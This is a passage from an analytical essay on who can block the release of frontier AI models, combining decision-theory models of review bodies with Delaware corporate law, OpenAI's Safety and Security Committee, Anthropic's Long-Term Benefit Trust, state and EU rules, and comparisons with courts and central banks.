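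The ratio is this high because management has already rejected most of the harmful proposals. The second reviewer sees 27 safe releases for every harmful one, so blocking a tenth of the safe ones means 2.7 mistaken blocks for every 0.7 harmful releases caught. If only 1% of proposals were harmful, the break-even ratio would rise to about 42. A release that might help someone start an epidemic could easily meet that threshold, but one that might embarrass the company probably would not. This is a good reason to confine a veto to severe harms.

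If the second reviewer merely copies management's verdict half the time, perhaps because management's briefing is her only information, harmful releases are 1.95% of proposals and blocked safe ones 13.05%. The second review then prevents 1.05 harmful releases per 100 proposals instead of 2.1. It also adds half as many blocked safe releases, so the break-even ratio stays at 3.9. But the review still takes the same money and time. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gains from more extensive evaluation against this expense. If the loss from a harmful release is ten times the loss from blocking a safe one, 100 independent second reviews are worth as much as avoiding 12.9 blocked safe releases. With half the verdicts copied, they are worth only 6.45. If the 100 reviews cost a company as much as ten blocked safe releases, they would therefore be worthwhile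 only if they were independent.

Copying management's decision does more damage if it happens mainly on harmful releases. This could happen if a briefing described safe models accurately but left out the worst test results of dangerous ones. If the reviewer copied management on half of the harmful releases and judged all the safe ones for herself, she would still block 8.1 extra safe releases per 100 proposals but prevent only 1.05 harmful ones. The break-even ratio would double to 7.7.

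The 1988 article also examined how large a committee should be and how many of its members should have to agree. The table applies these questions to the same invented numbers, assuming that all reviewers are equally accurate and, except in the copying row, independent. The last column shows how many times worse a harmful release must be than a blocked safe one before the arrangement is better than leaving the decision to management.

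| Who must approve | Harmful releases | Safe releases blocked | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 3.0% | 9.0% | – |
| Management and one reviewer | 0.9% | 17.1% | 3.9 |
| Management and one reviewer who copies half the time | 1.95% | 13.05% | 3.9 |
| Management and at least two of three reviewers | 0.65% | 11.3% | 1.0 |
| Management and all three reviewers | 0.08% | 31.0% | 7.5 |
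| Management and one reviewer, with an appeal to another | 1.53% | 9.8% | 0.6 |

Letting any one of three members block a release stops so many safe releases that it is worthwhile only if the possible harm is enormous. A majority vote gives up little protection and avoids most of these mistaken blocks. An appeal reduces them further, because a block then stands only if two people refuse. The power to override a block can therefore improve decisions if it belongs to someone who looks at the evidence afresh, and not to the managers who proposed the release.

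All these figures hold only if the members' errors are independent. Three committee members who read the same misleading report tend to make the same mistake, and their vote may then be little more reliable than one person's.

### How much a review body knows

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who can always reverse her subordinate but often knows less than he does. One of its examples is a board of directors and the company's managers. If the model is applied to a review body, the body is the superior, management is the subordinate, and the "projects" are different versions of a release, such as one with the present filters and another with better ones. This overstates the body's power, because the original superior can choose any project, whereas a review body can usually only refuse a release or set conditions on it.

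Both sides start out not knowing which version is best for them. The symbols are as follows.

- B is what the review body gains from its favourite version, and b is what management gains from its own favourite.
- α is the fraction of B that the body can expect if management's favourite goes out. β is the fraction of b that management can expect if the body's favourite goes out. The closer α and β are to 1, the more the two sides' interests coincide.
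- E is the probability that the body learns what each version is worth, and e is the probability that management does.
- C(E) and c(e) are the costs of the effort needed to reach those probabilities.

If the body has formal authority, the expected payoffs are:

Review body: EB + (1 − E)eαB − C(E)

Management: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e)

With probability E, the body knows which version it prefers and chooses it. Otherwise, if management is informed, the body approves whatever management proposes, because the expected payoff αB is better than nothing and picking a version blindly could be much worse. Management then has real authority without formal authority. If neither side is informed, nothing is released.

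Each side investigates until the gain from a little more effort equals the burden of making it. That gain is (1 − αe)B for the body and (1 − E)b for management. Management gains less from investigating the more often the body is informed and so able to impose its own choice.

Suppose that B and b are both 100, α and β are both 0.5, C(E) is 150E² and c(e) is 50e². Both conditions then hold when E is 0.2 and e is 0.8. The body makes its own choice in 20% of cases and approves management's in 64%, and nobody has a proposal in the other 16%. The body's payoff is 20 + 32 − 6, or 46. If α is the chance that both sides want the same version, the body overrules an informed management in only 8% of cases.

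Halving the body's cost of getting information, to 75E², lowers its payoff to 43.75. Both E and e become 0.5, so the body makes its own choice in half of all cases, but management is much less often ready with a proposal. With the original costs, the body could raise its payoff to 50 by giving up its authority, because management would then always investigate and the body would not need to.

That result does not justify abolishing a safety committee, because it assumes that management's favourite version is never worse for the body than no release at all. A model that helps someone spread a virus is far worse than no release. Aghion and Tirole gave the risk of very bad decisions as one reason for a superior to keep formal authority. They also noted that an uninformed superior need not approve automatically if one candidate project would harm her and the subordinate can prove which one it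 is. She can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal is not that project. A review body can likewise refuse to approve a release until management shows that the release lacks a particular danger, which gives even a poorly informed body some real authority.

The effect on effort also depends on what the subordinate is supposed to do. Aghion and Tirole contrasted their model, in which the subordinate searches for good ideas, with models of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong. More inspection makes taxpayers more honest, and it could also make engineers more careful about a filter test they know the model has to pass. Engineers are more likely to be discouraged if the body can reject whatever it dislikes, since they can't tell which work will be wasted. This is an economic reason for setting specific conditions, in addition to the moral reason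 that they leave less to the reviewers' discretion.

A review body can't count on management to supply the information it lacks. In the model, a subordinate gains from helping his superior investigate only if β is greater than e. In the numerical case, β is 0.5 and e is 0.8, so management expects more from getting its own way than from an informed body's choice, and does better by keeping quiet. A right to demand test results, or to commission outside reviewers as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can, is valuable because it works even when management would rather withhold the information.

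Management can also leave the body too little time. Aghion and Tirole showed that a superior is more likely to approve a decision without proper investigation when it is urgent. They mentioned company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives and then have little choice but to accept it. A manager whose release the body would dislike therefore has a reason to submit it late. They suggested, without working it out formally, that a late proposal might attract closer attention for that reason. A sensible review body would examine late proposals more closely and start work before the final report arrived.

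Requiring approval from two bodies, as Anthropic does for decisions that rest partly on marginal risk, may not double the scrutiny. When several superiors share the benefit of an investigation, each has an incentive to leave the work to the others. Aghion and Tirole found that with quadratic costs, as in the numerical case, this effect can leave the group less informed. If the superiors want different things, however, each may have more reason to check for herself.

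A low number of blocks is therefore poor evidence that a review body is weak. A patient superior may deliberately build a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, so that the subordinates keep investigating the others. A body that knows nothing will also issue few blocks. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing what evidence the body saw and whether management changed its plans because it expected a refusal.

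### Delegating to someone stricter

Even a well-informed chief executive may decide badly under pressure. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, found that society can benefit from appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does.

In a simplified version of the model, π is inflation, x is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages, and y is the gap between actual and normal employment. A shock u, which averages zero, hits employment after wages are fixed. Unexpected inflation raises employment, so y = π − x + u. Society wants y to equal k, a positive number, and its loss is π² + (y − k)². The central banker gives inflation a weight of w, compared with society's 1, and so minimises wπ² + (y − k)².

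1. People agree on wages. They know the banker's preferences but not the coming shock.
2. The shock hits. The banker takes x as given and chooses π = (x + k − u)/(1 + w).
3. People foresee this rule, so on average they expect x = k/w.
4. Inflation is therefore k/w − u/(1 + w), and employment differs from normal by wu/(1 + w).

A banker who shares society's preferences (w = 1) produces average inflation of k without raising average employment above normal. He is tempted to surprise people with inflation, but they expect it. A stricter banker is less tempted, so people expect less inflation and get less, but he also does less to protect employment from shocks.

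Suppose k and the variance of the shock are both 1. Leaving out a constant that no banker can change, society's expected loss is 1.5 if the banker shares its preferences, 0.74 if he gives inflation three times the weight society does, and 1.0 if he tolerates no inflation at all. If the variance rises to 4, the losses are 3.0, 2.6 and 4.0. The moderately strict banker still helps, but the one who tolerates no inflation is now worse than no delegation. Rogoff showed that, in general, the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

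An AI developer might face a similar temptation when a rival launches a model, though this applies Rogoff's idea and is not a finding of his paper. Suppose the developer decides in January that its model needs twelve weeks of testing. The rival launches in March, and managers who have learned nothing new about the danger now want to stop after four weeks. A review body that cares more about safety than the managers did even in January might insist on ten. If rivals know that the developer can't rush, they may feel less need to rush themselves, much as people who trust the central banker agree to smaller wage rises. If rivals take no notice, only the case for self-binding remains.

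But the rival's launch may have changed the risks as well as the managers' mood. If anyone can now get the same dangerous help from the rival's model, eight more weeks of testing may do little good. The delay may even do some harm if criminals are using the rival's model to attack hospitals and the delayed model would help defend those hospitals. A very strict review body will react too little to such changes. It should ignore the lost revenue but consider the new evidence about risk, though in practice management will present both in the same memo.

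In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, a look back at his earlier paper, Rogoff (2021) called this trade-off between commitment and flexibility "absolutely central". His example was Milton Friedman's proposal to write a fixed growth rate for the money supply into the US constitution. Friedman did not foresee the changes in payment systems that would have made the rule a mistake. A charter that named one safety test for all future models could go wrong in the same way.

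Later economists added an escape clause, which lets the central bank depart from its rule after a shock above a set size. The equivalent for a review body would be to let management override it, but only through a difficult process, such as a vote of the full board and a published explanation. Management would not use the override to save an ordinary launch date, but could in an emergency. Such a clause is useless if nobody invokes it in time. Rogoff thinks central banks made the recession deeper and longer by being slow to invoke it in 2008.

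A separate review body may be worth having even if it seems simpler to tie managers' bonuses to safety and let them decide. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's 'Conservative' Central Banker Restored*, examined the corresponding choice for governments, which can give a central banker a contract or a target instead of choosing a strict one. They found that a strict central banker was still worth having if the temptation to inflate varied with circumstances and the other tools could not remove that variation. For developers, pressure from rivals varies, and a bonus scheme written in January may not anticipate the pressure in March.

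Rogoff's referees raised a more basic objection, calling an independent central bank a superficial veil that a government could strip away whenever it liked. Rogoff answered that independence can create enough friction to matter even if a government could eventually remove it. By that argument, a review body needs a charter that management cannot change before the launch, even if management could change it later.

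### What the models take for granted

Suppose the chief executive thinks releasing a harmful product would be twice as bad as blocking a safe one, and the review body thinks it would be ten times as bad. Both can accept the break-even ratio of 3.9 and still disagree about the second approval, because the ratio doesn't determine whose estimate should count. Someone still has to resolve the original dispute about how to weigh a stranger's risk of infection against a patient's wait for treatment.

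The models can show that a veto is useful and how to make it more useful, but not that the review body has a right to it. A second approval could help a price-fixing cartel make fewer mistakes without giving it any right to fix prices. Aghion and Tirole assumed that a contract or the ownership of an asset had already put somebody in charge. Rogoff imagined society choosing a strict agent to serve society's interests, but a company that appoints a review body may choose members whose strictness suits the company.

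## What company law allows a review body to block

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law largely settles who can stop their releases. Under section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law, directors manage the company or direct the people who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate is the founding document a company files with the state, and directors normally need a shareholder vote to change it. A review body has to get any legal power to block a release from the directors, the certificate, or a contract the company was entitled to make.

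### Who can take the power away

A staff group such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gets its authority from the company's officers, who get theirs from the board. A chief executive may promise not to ship any model without the group's consent, but can withdraw that promise at any time. The group's authority is more secure if the board adopts the rule, because the chief executive must then follow it until the board changes it.

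Section 141(c) lets a board give nearly all its powers to a committee of one or more directors. The exceptions include changing the bylaws and approving mergers and other matters that by statute need shareholder approval. Releasing a product is not an exception, so a committee's decision to block a release can have the full legal force of a board decision. Only directors can be members, so a company that wants biologists to vote on the committee must first make them directors. The full board can usually take the power back by a majority vote at one meeting, or without a meeting if every director consents in writing.

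An outside body can get its power from a contract in which the company promises not to release a model without the body's approval. The company cannot cancel that promise alone. It has to renegotiate, wait for the contract to expire, or break it and risk a court order to pay damages or stop the release. A safety advocate might like such contracts because directors cannot take back the decision when circumstances change, but courts have been wary of them for the same reason.

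| Source of the power | Who can revoke it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's instruction to a staff group | The chief executive or the board | The same day |
| Board resolution giving power to a committee of directors | A majority of the board | One meeting |
| Contract with an outside body or its sponsor | Both parties together; the company alone only by breaking the contract | When the parties agree or the contract expires |
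| Certificate of incorporation | The directors and the shareholders, often including the holders of any protected class of shares | Days if a few people hold the votes, months at many listed companies |

### Contracts that tie the directors' hands

*West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024) concerned how far a board can limit its own authority by contract. When the investment bank Moelis & Company listed its shares in 2014, it agreed to get written approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking any of 18 kinds of action, which together covered almost everything a board might want to do. A pension fund that held shares sued, and Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery held the approval rights invalid under section 141(a).

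Laster separated ordinary commercial contracts from contracts that arrange a company's internal government. A bank may forbid a borrower to pay dividends until it repays its loan, and nobody thinks this gives the bank control of the board. The founder's agreement existed to decide who would run the company, rather than to support a commercial deal, and it removed too much of the directors' judgement. Laster accepted that the company could have given the founder much the same powers in its certificate, for instance by attaching them to a special share.

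By this reasoning, a contract that let a review body veto every release by an AI developer would have been at risk, since releasing models is most of what such a company does. A veto limited to a few catastrophic harms would have been easier to defend.

Delaware's legislature changed the law before any appeal was decided. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company agree, in a contract with a current or prospective shareholder, not to take certain actions without the consent of a named person or body. That person or body need not be a shareholder. A safety institute with no shares could not rely on the new section if it contracted with a developer directly, but a shareholder could make a contract with the developer that requires the institute's consent.

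The section does not let the company promise anything that would be unlawful in its certificate of incorporation, and directors still owe their usual duties when they sign and carry out the contract. The shareholders as a whole need not vote on the contract and may never see it, which weakens the argument that investors accepted the veto when they bought their shares.

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The court treated the agreement as voidable, meaning that it stood unless someone challenged it in time. It did not decide whether the agreement had violated section 141(a), so Laster's reasoning may still matter for contracts that section 122(18) does not cover.

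### Whether directors must be able to stop a dangerous release

Besides giving directors power, Delaware law requires them to monitor the company. The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid doctors improperly for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them the information they need. Later decisions allow a claim if the directors made no real attempt to set up such a system, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

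*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a shareholder could at least get past the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people, and the company had to recall all of them and halt production. According to the complaint, managers had seen test results pointing to contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule for when managers had to report a problem. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to continue, reasoning that the directors themselves needed a way to monitor a risk on which the whole business depended, and that managers' dealings with food inspectors were not enough.

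A company that sells frontier AI models depends on their safety in much the same way. Its directors would be unwise to let the chief executive decide whether they hear about dangerous test results.

In the *McDonald's* case (2023), Laster extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders had sued the company's former head of human resources for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upwards. He later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings they received. An officer in charge of safety at an AI developer who hid alarming evaluation results could face a similar claim.

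All three decisions support reports to the board much more than a veto. Suppose directors receive an honest account of the virus risk in the imagined March release, question the engineers, and approve the release anyway. They have probably met their duty of oversight even if the decision proves terrible, because Delaware courts rarely second-guess informed business decisions made in good faith. But directors may not knowingly let the company break the law for profit. If a review body reports that a release would be illegal, the board has to stop the release whether or not the body has a veto.

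The oversight cases also offer little protection to outsiders whom a release might harm. Directors owe the duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders, and any money recovered in a suit normally goes to the company. A person who caught the virus would need another legal ground to sue.

### What a public benefit changes

Section 365 of the same law requires PBC directors to balance profit against other interests. A director meets this duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Under section 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

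Directors who support a costly block are therefore fairly safe from investors who complain about lost revenue, and those who override it are about equally safe if they have considered the evidence and have nothing personal to gain. Public benefit corporation (PBC) law on its own allows a review body to be cautious but doesn't give its decisions priority over management's.

OpenAI accepted a stricter rule when it restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because a charity controlled the business, and each set conditions for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the PBC's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general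 intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

If the imagined company had this rule, its directors could not override the block to protect a quarter's revenue. But even directors who mainly wanted the revenue could still argue that hospital patients are part of humanity too, or that humanity will be worse off if a less careful rival gets to AGI first. The rule helps the review body by excluding one kind of reason, but it does not settle which decision serves the mission.

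Section 365 also states the duty to balance in mandatory terms, but OpenAI's certificate removes that duty for one class of decisions. OpenAI relies on section 141(a), which lets a certificate alter how directors exercise their powers. An investor might argue that section 141(a) does not extend to the balancing duty, and this argument appears to be untested in court.

### How the SSC's power reaches the business

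According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the nonprofit, not the public benefit corporation. It can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". This goes beyond OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which a model below the High threshold can normally proceed. The committee can act without showing that anyone broke a rule, because it can decide that the rule itself is too lax.

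The agreements also require the committee's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's, as Kolter does, so the chair has no legal duty to the PBC's investors. The other members may sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers who had campaigned against the original plan, doubted that even conscientious directors could keep their two sets of duties separate.

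The SSC's place in the nonprofit protects it from the PBC's management but also makes it legally an outside body to the company whose releases it reviews. Under Section 141(c), a board can give a committee it appoints the board's own powers. The nonprofit's board appointed the SSC, and the PBC is a separate corporation with its own directors.

OpenAI agreed to close the gap with a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. Under the memorandum, the contract gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, consistent with the practice before the restructuring. Since the nonprofit owns shares in the PBC, section 122(18) appears to permit the contract even if Laster was right about *Moelis*. The nonprofit can also appoint and remove the PBC's directors, so if the PBC resists, it can get the same result more slowly by replacing them.

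The SSC's power depends on the exact wording of the contract. If the committee has a right of approval, a model cannot ship until it agrees, so an unfinished review also blocks release. If it only has a right to halt, the model ships unless the committee acts in time. "Effective" approval could mean a formal veto or just a habit of asking first. The California Attorney General is entitled to a copy of the contract, but Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published the wording.

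OpenAI had also not published how it interprets "safety and security". A test of whether a model helps with viruses clearly falls within the term. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is a harder case, and Not For Private Gain asked whether the SSC had reviewed it. Management could avoid many blocks by classifying decisions as commercial, unless the SSC has a contractual right to decide what falls within its remit.

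The nonprofit's board defined the committee's authority in a written consent of 15 September 2024, which is also unpublished. Under ordinary company law, the same board could narrow that authority at its next meeting. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight directors of the nonprofit, and Not For Private Gain reports two more appointed in July 2026, so the other directors can outvote the committee's four members.

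The agreement with California makes such a vote riskier. OpenAI promised that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, and that the nonprofit would tell the Attorney General in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. The first promise seems to protect the power to halt, but the second implies that the board may change the committee's powers after giving notice. The agreement sets no minimum period for that notice, although the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission. California can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

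Investors also keep some influence. Not For Private Gain reports that the PBC's certificate lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months with two-thirds of their votes. The nonprofit appoints the replacements, so investors cannot install their own candidates this way, but they could remove directors who sided with the SSC too often.

The nonprofit has a financial interest of its own. It received a warrant, a right to further shares, that pays out if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would bias the SSC towards speed. The mission-only rule does not fully remove that risk, because committee members could tell themselves that a richer charity serves the mission.

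### A mandate from two attorneys general

Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, and under Delaware law the Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". If that is right, someone who represented the people at risk from a release helped set the terms on which the SSC can block it, which is not true of any ordinary company committee.

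The agreements also weaken the objection that review bodies answer to nobody. SSC members are directors of a charity and owe duties to its mission and its public beneficiaries. Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. The attorneys general are less likely to intervene because the committee was too cautious. But a committee that blocked models for reasons unconnected with the mission would breach the same duties.

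Calling this a public mandate is still a stretch. The attorneys general acted under their power to protect charitable assets, and no legislature asked them to decide who should approve AI models. They did not choose the committee's members and have no vote on its decisions. They agreed only not to oppose a restructuring that OpenAI wanted. Although the members are not public officials, the attorneys general's involvement gives the SSC public supervision and makes it harder for management to abolish the committee when it becomes inconvenient.

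Some critics thought the power would have no effect in practice. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. Kolter has since testified that his committee formally requested delays to two models. This is some evidence against the critics' view, though he did not describe a case in which management had resisted.

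### Anthropic's trust and the election of directors

The LTBT instead gets its power to elect directors from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, so that power fits within section 141(a) and avoids the objection in *Moelis*. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company created a special class of shares, Class T, for the trustees. These shares let the trust elect one of five directors at first and a majority later.

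Anthropic filed for a public offering of its shares on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust's Class T shares carry no other general vote and no right to profits. The founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A revised prospectus in November kept this division of power, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

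None of this lets the trustees stop a particular release by voting against it. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them and wait for the new board to act. The trustees could not order the directors to block a release, because directors owe their duties to the company whoever elected them, and Anthropic's prospectus describes the ordinary PBC duty to balance three interests. The trustees also have no disclosed power to dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, although a board majority could do so.

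The trust can lose its board majority if one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that on 7 October 2026, before the filing, the trust was entitled to elect four of seven directors but had filled only three of those seats. If its three directors had voted for a block and the other three against, the chief executive would have broken the tie.

The trust's approval of decisions that rest partly on marginal risk is a more direct check, but it comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, not the Class T shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article published four days before the filing, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

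Commentators disagree about how secure the trust's power is. *loops* found nothing in the certificate then in force that let other shareholders override the trust, and noted that converting the trust's shares into ordinary shares required its consent, but the trust agreement was unpublished. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had concluded that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the trust. After reading the new filing, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. Employees other than the founders will receive Class E shares, which vote only on "certain limited matters", and overruling the trust may be one of them.

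If Mowshowitz is right, management could defeat the trust in the kind of dispute the trust was created for, but only after winning over the staff. Doing so would be harder than outvoting a committee but easier than changing a certificate against the wishes of a protected shareholder.

Anthropic could combine the trust with a faster check. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, described a safety and risk committee of two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both elected by the trust. Under section 141(c), the board could authorise this committee to halt a release. Directors elected by the trust would then hold the veto, and the trust would not have to replace half the board for them to use it.

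### Rules from outside the company

Lawmakers have begun to regulate how AI developers govern themselves, but the main rules in California, New York and the European Union do not require an internal veto.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how its internal governance ensures that it follows its own procedures. The developer chooses who reviews and who decides, so it could comply by giving both roles to the chief executive, as long as the framework described this accurately.

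The law can still enforce a veto that a company has adopted voluntarily. If a developer's framework forbids release without a committee's approval, bypassing the committee may bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Doing so would also make an internal dispute a matter of legal compliance, and directors who knew about it and did nothing would face a greater risk of liability under *Caremark*.

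Companies may respond by promising less. Not For Private Gain called OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to comply with SB 53, a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The commitments it listed as missing include the SAG's responsibility for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient and the halt to development at the Critical level. The new framework refers to the Preparedness Framework for deployment governance, so California might try to enforce some of the older procedure, but OpenAI could reply that referring to the procedure does not commit it to following it. A developer can also remove a veto from its framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

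New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced that prohibition with disclosure duties much closer to California's. Even the original version would have let developers decide who inside the company judged whether a model created such a risk.

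The European Union comes closest to requiring a block. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to proceed with a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for overseeing those risks, which can go to a board committee or an independent body. But the Code does not require the overseers' approval for each release. If management finds the risks acceptable, overseers who disagree have only the powers the company has given them.

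In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House, which the Associated Press described as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Delaware law lets a company give a veto to a board committee more easily than to any other body, but the accord is voluntary, so each company's directors can still decide whether their committee can stop a release or is only told about it.

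## Comparison with courts, central banks, ethics committees and other unelected checks

Delaware law allows a company to give a review body a veto but does not establish that the body deserves one. Judges, central bankers and research ethics committees also block what others want to do without being elected, and people have argued about their right to do so for much longer. These arguments are usually about what the body can stop, who gave it that power, who can override it, what reasons it has to give, and how its members can lose their posts.

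### Courts and the counter-majoritarian difficulty

The US Supreme Court can refuse to apply a statute it finds unconstitutional, even if Congress passed it by a large majority. Such a ruling stands unless the Court later overrules it, or two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states agree to a constitutional amendment. The justices normally publish their reasons, though they often give few or none for emergency orders. They serve for life unless the House impeaches them and the Senate convicts.

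In *Federalist 78* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended life tenure for judges as a protection against pressure from the legislature. He thought the courts less dangerous than the other branches because they control neither the army nor the budget. They have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", he wrote, and they need the executive to carry out their rulings. A review body at an AI developer is in much the same position, since the engineers who would have to hold back a model work for management.

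Hamilton also denied that this power puts judges above the legislature. He argued that the Constitution expresses the people's will and legislators are only the people's agents, so a judge who refuses to apply an unconstitutional statute obeys the people rather than their agents. A review body could make the same argument for overruling a chief executive who ignores the charter. The argument works if the owners adopted the charter, but not if management wrote it and can rewrite it.

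Alexander Bickel, a constitutional scholar at Yale, objected in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962) that the people Hamilton had in mind were long dead. When the Court strikes down a statute, it defeats the elected representatives of people who are alive now. He called this the counter-majoritarian difficulty. He still defended judicial review, because judges have the time and the distance from politics to hold a society to its lasting principles, but he wanted them to use it sparingly. He also noticed that a court lends its prestige to whatever it upholds, and he recommended that it sometimes avoid ruling at all.

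That advice is useful to a review body because a company can quote the body's approval in its publicity. A body that has seen too little evidence could decline to give an opinion, provided its charter does not treat silence as consent.

Bickel's counter-majoritarian difficulty, that unelected judges can overrule elected majorities, is less serious inside a company because no majority elected the chief executive. A review body that blocks a release also does not strike down a law, since the law usually permits the release without requiring it.

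The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron went further than Bickel and rejected the judges' power altogether, at least for societies in good working order. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) assumed a society with a working democratic legislature and competent courts, whose members take rights seriously but disagree in good faith about what those rights are. He then asked who should settle the disagreements, considering both outcomes (which institution is likelier to get the answer right) and process (whose voice the decision respects). He found the reasons about outcomes inconclusive. Judges explain their decisions carefully, for example, but spend much of their effort on legal texts and precedents instead of the moral question. He argued that the reasons about process are clear, because voters have an equal say in choosing legislators but none when nine judges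 vote among themselves.

His argument does not transfer well to an AI developer, because a developer does not meet the first assumption. Neither management nor the review body gives the public an equal say, so neither has a better claim based on its process. The choice between them therefore has to rest on arguments about outcomes, which are inconclusive.

Defenders of judicial review answer Waldron partly by comparing the mistake of failing to protect a right with the mistake of protecting it too much. If the first is worse, a second institution with a veto can be worth having even if judges are no wiser than legislators. Criminal courts similarly let some guilty people go in order to convict fewer innocent ones. *In Defense of Judicial Review* adds that an opponent must show that the gain in outcomes does not outweigh the loss in process. For AI releases, this comparison again favours a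 veto only over severe harms.

Hutchinson (2009) objected from a more strongly democratic position. He doubted that anyone can reliably identify the correct answer to a dispute about rights, which would make claims about better outcomes depend on claims about process. He would be partly right about an AI release. Biologists can test whether a model helps a novice through a step in growing a virus, but they cannot test how long hospitals should wait for it in order to reduce that risk.

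### Deferential and searching review

A reviewer can ask whether the original decision was reasonable or whether it was right, and there are many possible tests in between. Lawyers call the test a reviewer applies the standard of review.

American courts defer to government agencies on many decisions, setting a decision aside only if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". This usually means that the agency ignored something important or cannot explain how its evidence led to its conclusion. In the *State Farm* case (1983), the US road safety regulator had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because the regulator had not properly considered keeping a requirement for airbags alone, but the Court did not decide that cars needed airbags.

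Under a searching standard, the court decides the question afresh. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal courts have decided for themselves what a statute means, even if the agency that administers it reads it differently. In a parallel debate among constitutional scholars, James Bradley Thayer proposed in 1893 that courts strike down a statute only if the legislature's mistake was so clear that no rational person could dispute it.

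Suppose the charter in the imagined March release forbids shipping if the filters miss more than one dangerous request in a thousand. Management tests 2,000 such requests and the filters miss one. A deferential body would clear the model because the measured rate is half the limit. A searching body would have a reason to block it, because the sample is small enough that the true rate could be nearly three in a thousand. Even with no misses, management would need to test about 3,000 requests to be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit.

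Deferential review suits questions on which management knows more and has little reason to deceive itself, such as how best to repair a filter, while searching review suits those on which its interests distort its judgement, such as whether a competitor's launch justifies less testing. One body can use both, for example by deciding for itself whether the evidence is complete and the test strong enough, then accepting any reasonable plan for meeting the standard.

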